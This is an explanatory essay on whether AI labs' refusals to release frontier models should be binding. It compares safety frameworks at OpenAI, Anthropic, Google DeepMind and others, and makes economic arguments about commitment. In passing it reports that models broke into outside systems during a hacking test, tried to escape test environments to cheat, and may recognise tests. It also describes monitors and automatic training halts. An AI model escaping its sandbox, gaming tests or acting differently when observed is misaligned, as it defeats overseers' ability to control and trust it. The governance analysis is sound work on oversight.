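# Should decisions to withhold an AI model be left to company leaders or made binding?

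## How a lab decides whether to release a model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. The companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called labs. Releasing a model means making it available to customers or the public, and a lab mostly decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Labs usually decide that it is, sometimes after a delay, but occasionally they decide that it isn't. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

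In the debate over who controls the release of AI models, "refusal" means a company declining to proceed with a model of its own, though AI researchers mostly use the word for a chatbot turning down a user's request. A lab can decline to train a model, to let its own staff use it, or to release it, and these decisions prevent different things.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most leading labs have set out in advance how they plan to decide whether to release a model, in a published policy on severe risks called a safety framework. It states which dangerous abilities the lab tests for, what protections it will require and who makes the final decision. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.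 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They added that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the lab will delay release or further development until they are. The idea took shape in 2023. That October, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* called on the major AI companies to promptly lay out detailed if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny, to cover the time until regulation was ready.

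The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In this example, the lab could offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract the advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A lab that could not do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

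The trigger for such a rule is the finding that puts it into effect. Evaluators can't directly test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since that would mean building one, so they use easier tasks, such as answering expert questions in biology. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from the dangerous capability. Passing them shows only that the capability may be near, and the lab can set the trigger at that point to leave a buffer.

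If-then commitments were appealing partly for a political reason. People who expected dangerous models within a year or two could sign the same commitment as people who never expected them, because the second group would have to do little more than some testing. Critics objected from the start. *Taking control* (2023) argued that under a responsible scaling policy, the company itself decides how much risk is worth taking, and nobody holds it to account if it breaks its word. This objection applies more to leaving the rule in the company's hands than to the if-then form, which a regulator could adopt and enforce just as well.

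### One model's path to release

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because OpenAI published its own accounts of several of the steps before the release.

A lab begins by training the model on vast amounts of text and then puts it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In the summer of 2026, while Astra was still in training, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, including part of Astra's training, and tightened the security of its research computers. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and restarted on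 28 August. OpenAI did not say in that post or its next one who ordered the pause.

Much more junior staff can also stop a training run. Automated monitors watch the models as they work and alert the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue.

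By November, some of these stops no longer required a person to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that models in the research stage train without an internet connection, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

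Internal use of a model overlaps with its training. Staff use a new model on the lab's own code and experiments well before customers can, and a lab can restrict this internal use too. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it suspended internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for clearance.

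The lab then tests the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracks three kinds: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In each category, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

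The lab has to use judgment, because no single score settles how dangerous a model is. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in the model's training data. Its staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become known. Astra did well on those too, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. A lab can still release a model after such a finding, but only once safeguards are in place.

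The safeguards have to protect against both malicious users and a model that does harm on its own. For each release, OpenAI's staff write a report on the ways severe harm could come about, how well the safeguards work against each, and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions.

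The group has to weigh results like Astra's. In a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden hacking work, Astra declined 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve therefore got past Astra, and OpenAI relied on further safeguards, such as automated filters and the tracking of suspicious accounts, to catch the rest. In another test, which used hacking tasks hard enough to encourage cheating, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but it may be weaker evidence than it appears, since models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. No test can establish whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept, so somebody has to decide.

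At OpenAI, leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and leadership then accepts or rejects the residual risk. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

A lab can release a model to some users and withhold it from others. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and only later to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers, as Axios described in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its strongest hacking abilities remained available only to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch, still describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Many decisions that look from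 outside like a simple release also withhold the model from some users or for some purposes.

### Shareholders, evaluators and regulators

Shareholders rarely have a direct say in a particular release. In an ordinary company they elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders also supply much of the money for training, which the lab earns back by releasing models. A chief executive who shelves a finished model gives up revenue that investors were counting on.

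Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Centre for the Governance of AI, September 2026) reports that they have so far mostly done this before release and through an external interface, with little view of what goes on inside the company. The heads of several labs have since promised "embedded" assessments, in which evaluators get access much like an employee's to staff, systems and documents. Evaluators would then know much more, but this access would not by itself give them the power to stop anything. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides when a release warrants outside testing.

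Regulators have begun to set some of the terms. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its subjects include risk assessment, reporting on models and incident response. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has taken a more modest role. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is offering to help develop good practice and does not want to impose requirements.

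### What a lab can take back

The stakes of a release decision depend on whether the lab can reverse it later. Customers normally use a frontier model over the internet, while the model runs on computers that the lab controls. The lab can withdraw this hosted access by banning a user, disabling a feature or switching off the whole model. Withdrawing access doesn't undo harm already done. If a criminal has used the model to write an attack program, closing their account doesn't delete the program, but it can stop them from using the model to write another.

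Once a lab publishes a model's weights, the long lists of numbers that hold what the model has learned, it can't take them back, so any decision to withhold them has to come before then. Anyone can copy published weights, run the model on their own machines, and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model in 2025, and wanted extra testing partly because it could never retract the weights, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

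Theft has much the same effect as release, which is why the Carnegie Endowment's example covers storage as well. A lab that withholds a dangerous model still has the weights on its computers, where they could be stolen.

A lab can keep using a model it has decided not to release. Inside the company, the model may work with fewer restrictions than any customer would get, close to valuable code and to the systems that train its successors. Even before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs. It considered these its highest-risk work because they can combine a very capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The break-in happened during a test, so a ban on releasing the models involved would not have prevented it. AISI also now sees risks emerging earlier, during development.

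Refusing to train a model prevents more harm than either of the other refusals, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. But it is also the decision a lab makes with the least evidence, because researchers can only forecast what a model will be able to do before training, whereas by release they have weeks of test results. A lab that does not train the model also gives up whatever it would have learned about making such models safe. OpenAI compromised by holding back its largest run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

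A power to block only release therefore comes too late for some dangers, but anyone with the power to halt training has to decide on much thinner evidence. In Astra's case, people at several levels could have said no, from the staff who answered the alarms to the board, but leadership could overrule most of them. This leaves open who should be able to say no and who, if anyone, should be able to reverse that decision.

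## What makes a refusal binding

A refusal is binding when a lab's leadership cannot set it aside alone. It doesn't have to be final, since somebody else, such as the board of directors, a regulator or a court, may still be able to lift it.

Suppose a lab's safety framework forbids the release of any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, until the lab has safeguards that block such help. The head of safety finds that a new model has this ability and that the safeguards are too weak, and refuses to approve the release. The chief executive disagrees. The chief executive could declare that the tests, properly read, show no such ability, or accept the finding and overrule the refusal. The chief executive could also rewrite the framework, replace the head of safety with someone more likely to approve the release, or release the model without approval and see whether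 anyone acts.

Closing four of these routes achieves little if the fifth stays open. There are therefore five questions to ask of any refusal:

- What triggers it, and who judges whether the trigger has occurred?
- Who can override it, that is, decide to proceed despite it?
- Who can change the rule behind it, and how fast?
- Who can dismiss the person or body that holds the power to refuse, or cut off their funding?
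- Who can enforce it after a breach?

A refusal is not binding if the chief executive alone can decide whether the conditions for withholding a model have been met, override the refusal, change the rule or dismiss the person who refused. The usual danger with enforcement is that nobody has the power to enforce the rule. Such a rule may still influence people who want to keep their word, but it does little to restrain anyone else.

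The answers are a matter of degree. A chief executive who needs the board's consent is more constrained if the directors are well informed and hard to persuade than if they approve every proposal. Even so, the questions help distinguish whether a refusal is binding from several other qualities that people easily confuse with it.

### Strict, automatic, independent and permanent refusals

How strict a refusal is depends on how much it forbids, which is a separate matter from whether it is binding. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That is about as strict as a decision on release can be. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) puts the company's steps under the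 heading "Voluntary Actions", and a company that stops voluntarily can choose to resume. A very lenient rule can still be binding. If a lab could not publish one particular model's weights without a court's permission, that refusal would be binding even if the lab remained free to do anything else.

Automatic refusals, such as OpenAI's halt for models that reach the internet during training, take effect without anyone having to decide. This protects against slow or inattentive staff, but not against leaders who can order the run to restart or have the monitor switched off. A board may deliberate for weeks before issuing a veto, but the chief executive may then be unable to override it.

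Independence helps make a refusal binding, because a reviewer who owes nothing to the chief executive is harder to pressure, but a reviewer without the power to stop a release can only give advice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars the outside experts who review the company's risk reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. These experts can publish their disagreements, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them, but they cannot stop a release.

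Finally, a binding refusal can be short. A two-week hold is binding if leadership can't shorten it, unlike an indefinite ban that the chief executive can lift tomorrow. Most refusals in safety frameworks, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, are meant to end once the safeguards are good enough.

### Hard cases

A company can have a firm rule and still be free to rewrite it the day before a release, so whether the rule is binding depends on who can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. The policy therefore binds the chief executive, since leadership can't change it alone, but it doesn't bind the company as a whole. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by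 the day it takes effect, so it could relax a rule in the morning and release a model under the new one in the afternoon.

Firm wording offers little protection against this. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which had been in the policy since its first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

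OpenAI's procedure gives outsiders even less warning. Its legal team oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and presents material ones to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which leaves unclear whether the directors must agree. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so the public could learn of a looser rule several weeks after the company released a model under it.

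*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework of February 2025. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and in August it published the final framework without those thresholds. Since the thresholds were only in a draft, xAI may not have broken any rule, but anyone who had relied on the draft would have been misled.

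A waiting period would make a rule harder to escape. A lab could specify, for instance, that a weaker rule takes effect only after 90 days, or applies only to models it has not yet begun to train. Employees, investors and regulators would then have time to object while the old rule was still in force. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's includes such a period.

Another hard case is a veto whose holder the chief executive can dismiss. Anthropic's policy comes close to giving the Responsible Scaling Officer a veto. The chief executive and the officer together make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. Read literally, this requires both to agree. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them and does not protect the officer from dismissal. If the chief executive can immediately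 replace the officer with someone who agrees, leadership can still override the refusal alone.

Having to dismiss the officer first does make the veto harder to override. Colleagues would notice the dismissal, directors might ask about it, and the officer could explain in public what had happened. Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns. A chief executive might therefore give way to an officer they could legally remove. This protection is worth having, but it doesn't make the veto binding. The veto would be binding if the board alone could dismiss the officer, and if a refusal stayed in force until someone other than the chief executive had reviewed it. The officer would also need a secure budget, because someone with no staff to run the tests will rarely have the evidence to refuse.

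A power to refuse can be binding even if nobody has ever used it, because the definition concerns what leadership could do if a refusal came. An unused power can also affect decisions. Executives who expect the board to block a release may delay it themselves, so the board never has to vote. But directors who never look closely at a release will also never block one, and the two boards look the same from outside.

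One sign that a power to refuse is binding is that leadership has changed its plans after a warning from the people who hold it. Another is that those people hear about a decision before it takes effect. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report and then "promptly" share it and their decisions with the board and the trust. Directors who disagree have to reverse a decision, which is harder than withholding consent, and by then people may already be using the model.

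### How discretion moves into the trigger

The last hard case is a rule that is exact but leaves leadership to judge whether it has been triggered. Suppose a lab forbids the release of any model that scores above 60 on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and only the board can grant exceptions or change the number. Leadership can't override or rewrite this rule, but its staff choose the questions, decide how hard to press the model for its best answers, and judge whether a score of 61 is real or the result of test questions leaking into the training data. These are legitimate technical decisions, and OpenAI had to make one of them when it tested Astra. They also give an executive who wants to release the model several ways to do so without breaking the rule.

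A rule of this kind moves discretion from the release decision to the definition and measurement of the trigger. More careful drafting can narrow that discretion but probably can't remove it, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of research.

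Anthropic defines "dramatic" as double the earlier rate of progress. In its example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of their models grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. To apply the definition, someone has to estimate the past rate, predict what the rate would have been without AI, and decide whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the difference.

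In July 2026, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress from slowing. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold growth a year without AI, but stayed at ninefold with AI researchers. AI would have doubled the pace, because ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth in one, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress gives no particular reason to expect. The argument is reasonable, but this was the second time in just over three months that the company had revised the threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". The definition matters because once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer for any risk report about it that the company publishes with significant redactions.

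Other labs leave room for discretion at different points. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but decides whether it actually has through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a model more closely when it reaches an "alert threshold". If the assessors conclude that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous capability is still distant, they may move the alert threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

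Labs have reasons for wanting this latitude. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change may well have improved the assessments, but it also meant that staff would decide what counted as enough evidence, possibly after seeing the results.

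A rule that leaves some discretion in place can still settle who exercises it, when, and what happens if they are unsure. If the board approves a test before anyone has seen the scores, leadership can't pick a more convenient one later. Having an outside body judge whether the trigger for withholding a model has been met would remove that option entirely. A lab can also decide that doubt counts against release, as OpenAI has done when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But if leadership also judges whether there is enough doubt, it can set this default aside.

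### What the labs' policies provide

The Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, did not replace OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which the company still described as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as the newest. The newest version of Google DeepMind's policy that the company lists is 3.1, from April.

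*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, covers three more policies: Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework, and a Microsoft document also called the Frontier Governance Framework. For these three companies, the table gives the wording and provisions that Stelling and colleagues found in the versions they assessed. The companies may have revised them since.

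| Lab | What triggers a refusal, and who judges | Who can override it | Who can change the rule | Who can dismiss the judge | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "holistic judgment" of the evidence; the Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides | Leadership can go against the group's advice; the board "may reverse a decision" | Legal team oversees; a board committee sees material changes; published up to 30 days later | Not specified | California and EU authorities, under the laws the framework serves |
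| Anthropic | A risk report; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" | The same two people, except that some cases relying on rivals' risks need board and trust approval | The board, after consulting the trust; published by the day of effect | Not specified | Yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" |
| Google DeepMind | Capability tests, then a finding by the "appropriate governance function" | Not specified | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates | Not specified | No outside enforcer named |
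| Meta | A model that "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario | A leadership team appears, but no board committee | Meta "will update" the framework as it observes released models | No risk officer | No internal audit |
| Microsoft | Capability tests; designated senior executives manage the risk | No clear role for the board | Reviews every six months | A Chief Responsible AI Officer, with unclear duties | "Independent internal audit" |
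| xAI | Risks that are "material and unjustifiable"; the company "may" then shut a system down | Vague protocol, no board committee | xAI changed several commitments from "would" to "may" in August 2025 | No risk officer | xAI reviews its own adherence; protection for whistleblowers |

Two provisions in the table come close to a binding refusal. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision to release a model, and the Preparedness Framework gives leadership no stated power to overrule the board. But the directors have to act to stop a release, so it goes ahead if they are slow, divided or unaware of the problem.

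Anthropic's provision has the opposite default but covers much less. When the company's case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. If they do nothing, the report is not approved. In all other cases, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. The officer presumably decides whether the comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in the case, since the officer's duties include making "judgment calls on policy interpretation." Someone the rule is supposed to check would therefore have a say in when it applies.

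For Google DeepMind, most of the five questions have no public answer. A release needs the approval of the "appropriate governance function", but the framework doesn't say whether that is a committee of directors, a single executive or something else. The same function can let the company skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 of the framework named three internal councils, and version 3.0 replaced their names with the current phrase. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the update, calls that section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

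Enforcement is weak for all six companies, partly because of how they have answered the other questions. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage, a thousand times the maximum fine. The bigger problem is that a lab can hardly violate a framework that lets its own leaders decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator could punish a lab for skipping a required assessment, but much less easily for completing it and reaching a convenient conclusion.

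The law may also apply to a different document from the one people argue about. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance framework, so violating the policy does not automatically violate the framework. A company's charter or contracts might give a refusal more legal force than a safety framework can.

### Scoring the frameworks

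Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed all twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. These were the six in the table plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. The study first appeared in December 2025.

The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero meant that its framework did not mention the criterion, and 50 per cent meant that it covered the criterion moderately well but with important gaps. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another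 scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since other dangerous industries took decades to develop these practices. But most companies could have scored far higher by adopting what their competitors had already put in writing. A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

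One criterion that bears directly on refusals is whether the company has a policy to pause development if it can't achieve the required safeguards. The highest score was 50 per cent, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each received. Microsoft scored 25 per cent, Google DeepMind 10 per cent and Cohere zero.

The four leading scores cover commitments of very different strength. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, while xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", yet both received 50 per cent. The researchers called xAI's wording heavily hedged. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it is based on the 2025 policy and the company has since removed the unilateral pause. The criterion gives a fair picture of how rare firm commitments were in 2025, but it is a poor guide to which lab is most tightly bound now.

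The study also compared containment measures, which keep a model from being stolen or escaping, with deployment measures, which keep people from misusing a model after its release. The best score was 74 per cent for containment and 40 per cent for deployment. Sixty per cent of each score depended on how precisely the company defined its measures, and 40 per cent on its proof that they were sufficient. Amazon led on containment, with 90 per cent for precision and 50 for proof. It gave nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for the lead on deployment, with 50 per cent for precision and 25 for proof.

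Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity, while people guarding against misuse have no comparable methods. If they are right, it is easier to write a binding rule about storing a model than about releasing one. An auditor can check whether a lab encrypts its weights to a stated standard. No company had committed to an equally definite standard for release, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. Without a number like that, whoever is in charge has to make the judgment.

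The governance scores are consistent with this. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for defining how they decide whether to proceed or stop, the strongest result on decision-making. But seven scored 10 per cent or less for having people who can challenge management on those decisions.

All of these scores are based on published documents, but a company may have strict internal procedures that it doesn't publish, or publish promises that it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's testing, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also checked only whether a process existed, not whether it was any good, so a company could score well for a threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous. The scoring involved judgment too, and the study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework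 of G42, which came third.

A company's conduct can differ widely from its written policy. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, then paused the release of new advanced models in November. Someone who had read only the policy would have expected less caution, but would have been right that leadership was free to choose. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish strong practice from strong paperwork. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only procedure, so the reviewers could confirm that the right people had signed a risk report without assessing whether they should have signed it.

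## The case for binding refusals

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026, although nobody could have forced them to. Supporters of binding refusals therefore have to explain what is wrong with leaving the choice to leaders who chose caution. They offer three arguments, based on the lab's conflict of interest, the difficulty of keeping a promise that requires sacrifice, and the rights of the people at risk. Each argument can succeed or fail separately, and they support giving the power to refuse to different parties.

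### Conflict of interest

This argument has three premises. A lab earns money by releasing a model. If the model does harm, most of it falls on people outside the lab. People who weigh mainly their own gains and losses will sometimes approve a release that makes society as a whole worse off. If all three are true, the lab's leadership shouldn't make the final decision.

Suppose releasing a model would earn the lab $2 billion and benefit society by $3 billion in total, including the lab's share. The expected harm is $5 billion, of which the lab would bear $500 million. The lab would gain $1.5 billion from the release, while society as a whole would lose $2 billion. Because the lab bears only a tenth of the harm, it would profit from the release as long as the expected harm was below $20 billion, but society would gain only if the expected harm was below $3 billion. Between those two figures,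 the lab would profit from a release that it ought to refuse.

Few people would dispute that labs make money by releasing models. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, as Jackson noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer. Leaders may not weigh mainly their lab's own interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up revenue to hold models back. But the argument for binding refusals requires only that those interests sway some close decisions, and leaders may not notice when they do. An executive who is eager to release a model can sincerely believe that a worrying test score is a false alarm.

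Leaders still have a conflict of interest even though they share some of the danger. If a model killed everyone, its builders would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But someone who stands to make a fortune may accept a risk of death that a person with nothing to gain would refuse.

The main objection is that the law and the market already penalise labs for harm. Victims can sue, and customers, staff and investors can leave. In the example, the lab would withhold the model without a veto if it had to bear more than 2 of the expected harm of 5. Its share would only have to rise from 10 per cent to just over 40 per cent.

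Leaving the decision to company leaders may well work for harms that a company can afford to pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI-related loss seen so far, but says that catastrophic risks "are another story".

One reason is that a company can't lose more than it has. The expected harm of 5 might be a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that costs 500. If the company is worth 50, courts, customers and investors together can take at most 50 from it, so its expected loss is only 0.5. Tougher courts or angrier customers wouldn't raise that figure.

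The law is also immature. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that other dangerous industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability regimes, and calls the equivalents for AI "nascent or absent". The experts thought cost-effective precautions by companies and governments would reduce all 24 of the risks they considered, but still put the probability of catastrophic harm above 10 per cent for five of them. These figures are judgments, but they suggest that disasters too large for a company to pay for are not a negligible part of the problem.

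Compulsory insurance would make the objection stronger. An insurer that had to pay the full 500 would charge at least 5 for cover, so the lab would lose money on the release. But the insurer would need to have 500, and would have to estimate a 1 in 100 risk without data from past disasters. If no insurer would cover a model, the lab couldn't legally release it, so the insurers' refusal would in effect be binding.

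Making a lab pay for all the harm can also make it too cautious, because the lab doesn't receive all the benefit. At an expected harm of 2.5, releasing the model would give society a net gain of 0.5. But the lab would lose 0.5, because it would earn 2 and pay 2.5, so it would withhold the model.

If the conflict of interest is the problem, the veto should go to someone who doesn't profit from the release. Directors with large shareholdings could bind the chief executive, but they would have the same financial reasons to approve the release.

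### Promises that become costly to keep

Even a lab whose leaders cared only about the public good could have reason to bind itself. The economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that policymakers who always choose the best action at the time can do worse, by their own standards, than they would by following a fixed rule.

"Rules Rather than Discretion", a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. The government could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But people can predict that it will make sense to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then builds dams. It has made the best available choice at each point and still ended up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain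 would have prevented this.

The same reasoning applies to a lab that promises to withhold dangerous models:

1. The lab benefits if other people believe the promise. Good researchers join, customers sign contracts, and legislators see less need to intervene.
2. These people have to decide whether to trust the lab before they know whether it will keep its word.
3. When a dangerous model arrives, refusing to release it is expensive, and the lab has already received the benefits of being trusted.
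4. Other people can see this coming, so they won't believe a promise that the lab will later want to break.

A lab can gain by giving up its power to break a promise to withhold dangerous models. Suppose trust is worth 4 to the lab in each period between major releases, one model in five is dangerous enough to call for a refusal, and each refusal reduces the lab's payoff by 3. A binding promise is then worth 4 − 3/5 = 3.4 per period on average. If everyone expects the lab to break the promise, nobody trusts it and it never refuses, so the promise is worth 0.

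The lab would do even better, at 4, if people trusted its promise and it never refused, but only for as long as it could fool them. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found the same ranking for a central bank that promises low inflation. Cheating a trusting public is best for the bank, keeping to a rule comes next, and discretion is worst. A bank with discretion usually gets the worst result because the public knows it is tempted to cheat.

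In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) described companies' legal right to be sued as "the power to make a promise", because few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly claims that even an AI company that sincerely wants to keep up its safety standards can't credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement.

Binding refusals can also protect leaders from pressure. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which makes it pointless to threaten the staff. Similarly, a chief executive whose investors demanded a release could truthfully reply that the decision belonged to someone else.

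### Whether reputation is enough

The usual reply is that a lab that expects to stay in business has good reason to keep its promises even when they aren't binding. Telser's *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (1987) describes agreements that last without a court or referee because each side would lose more from ending them than it would gain from cheating.

In the example, a lab that breaks its promise saves 3 now but loses the value of being trusted later. Suppose that nobody ever trusts it again, and that it values the next period at a fraction *w* of the present one, the period after that at *w*², and so on. It will keep the promise if

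3 ≤ 3.4*w* + 3.4*w*² + 3.4*w*³ + … = 3.4*w* / (1 − *w*).

This is true when *w* is at least 3/6.4, or about 0.47. So a lab that cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one would keep its word without being forced to.

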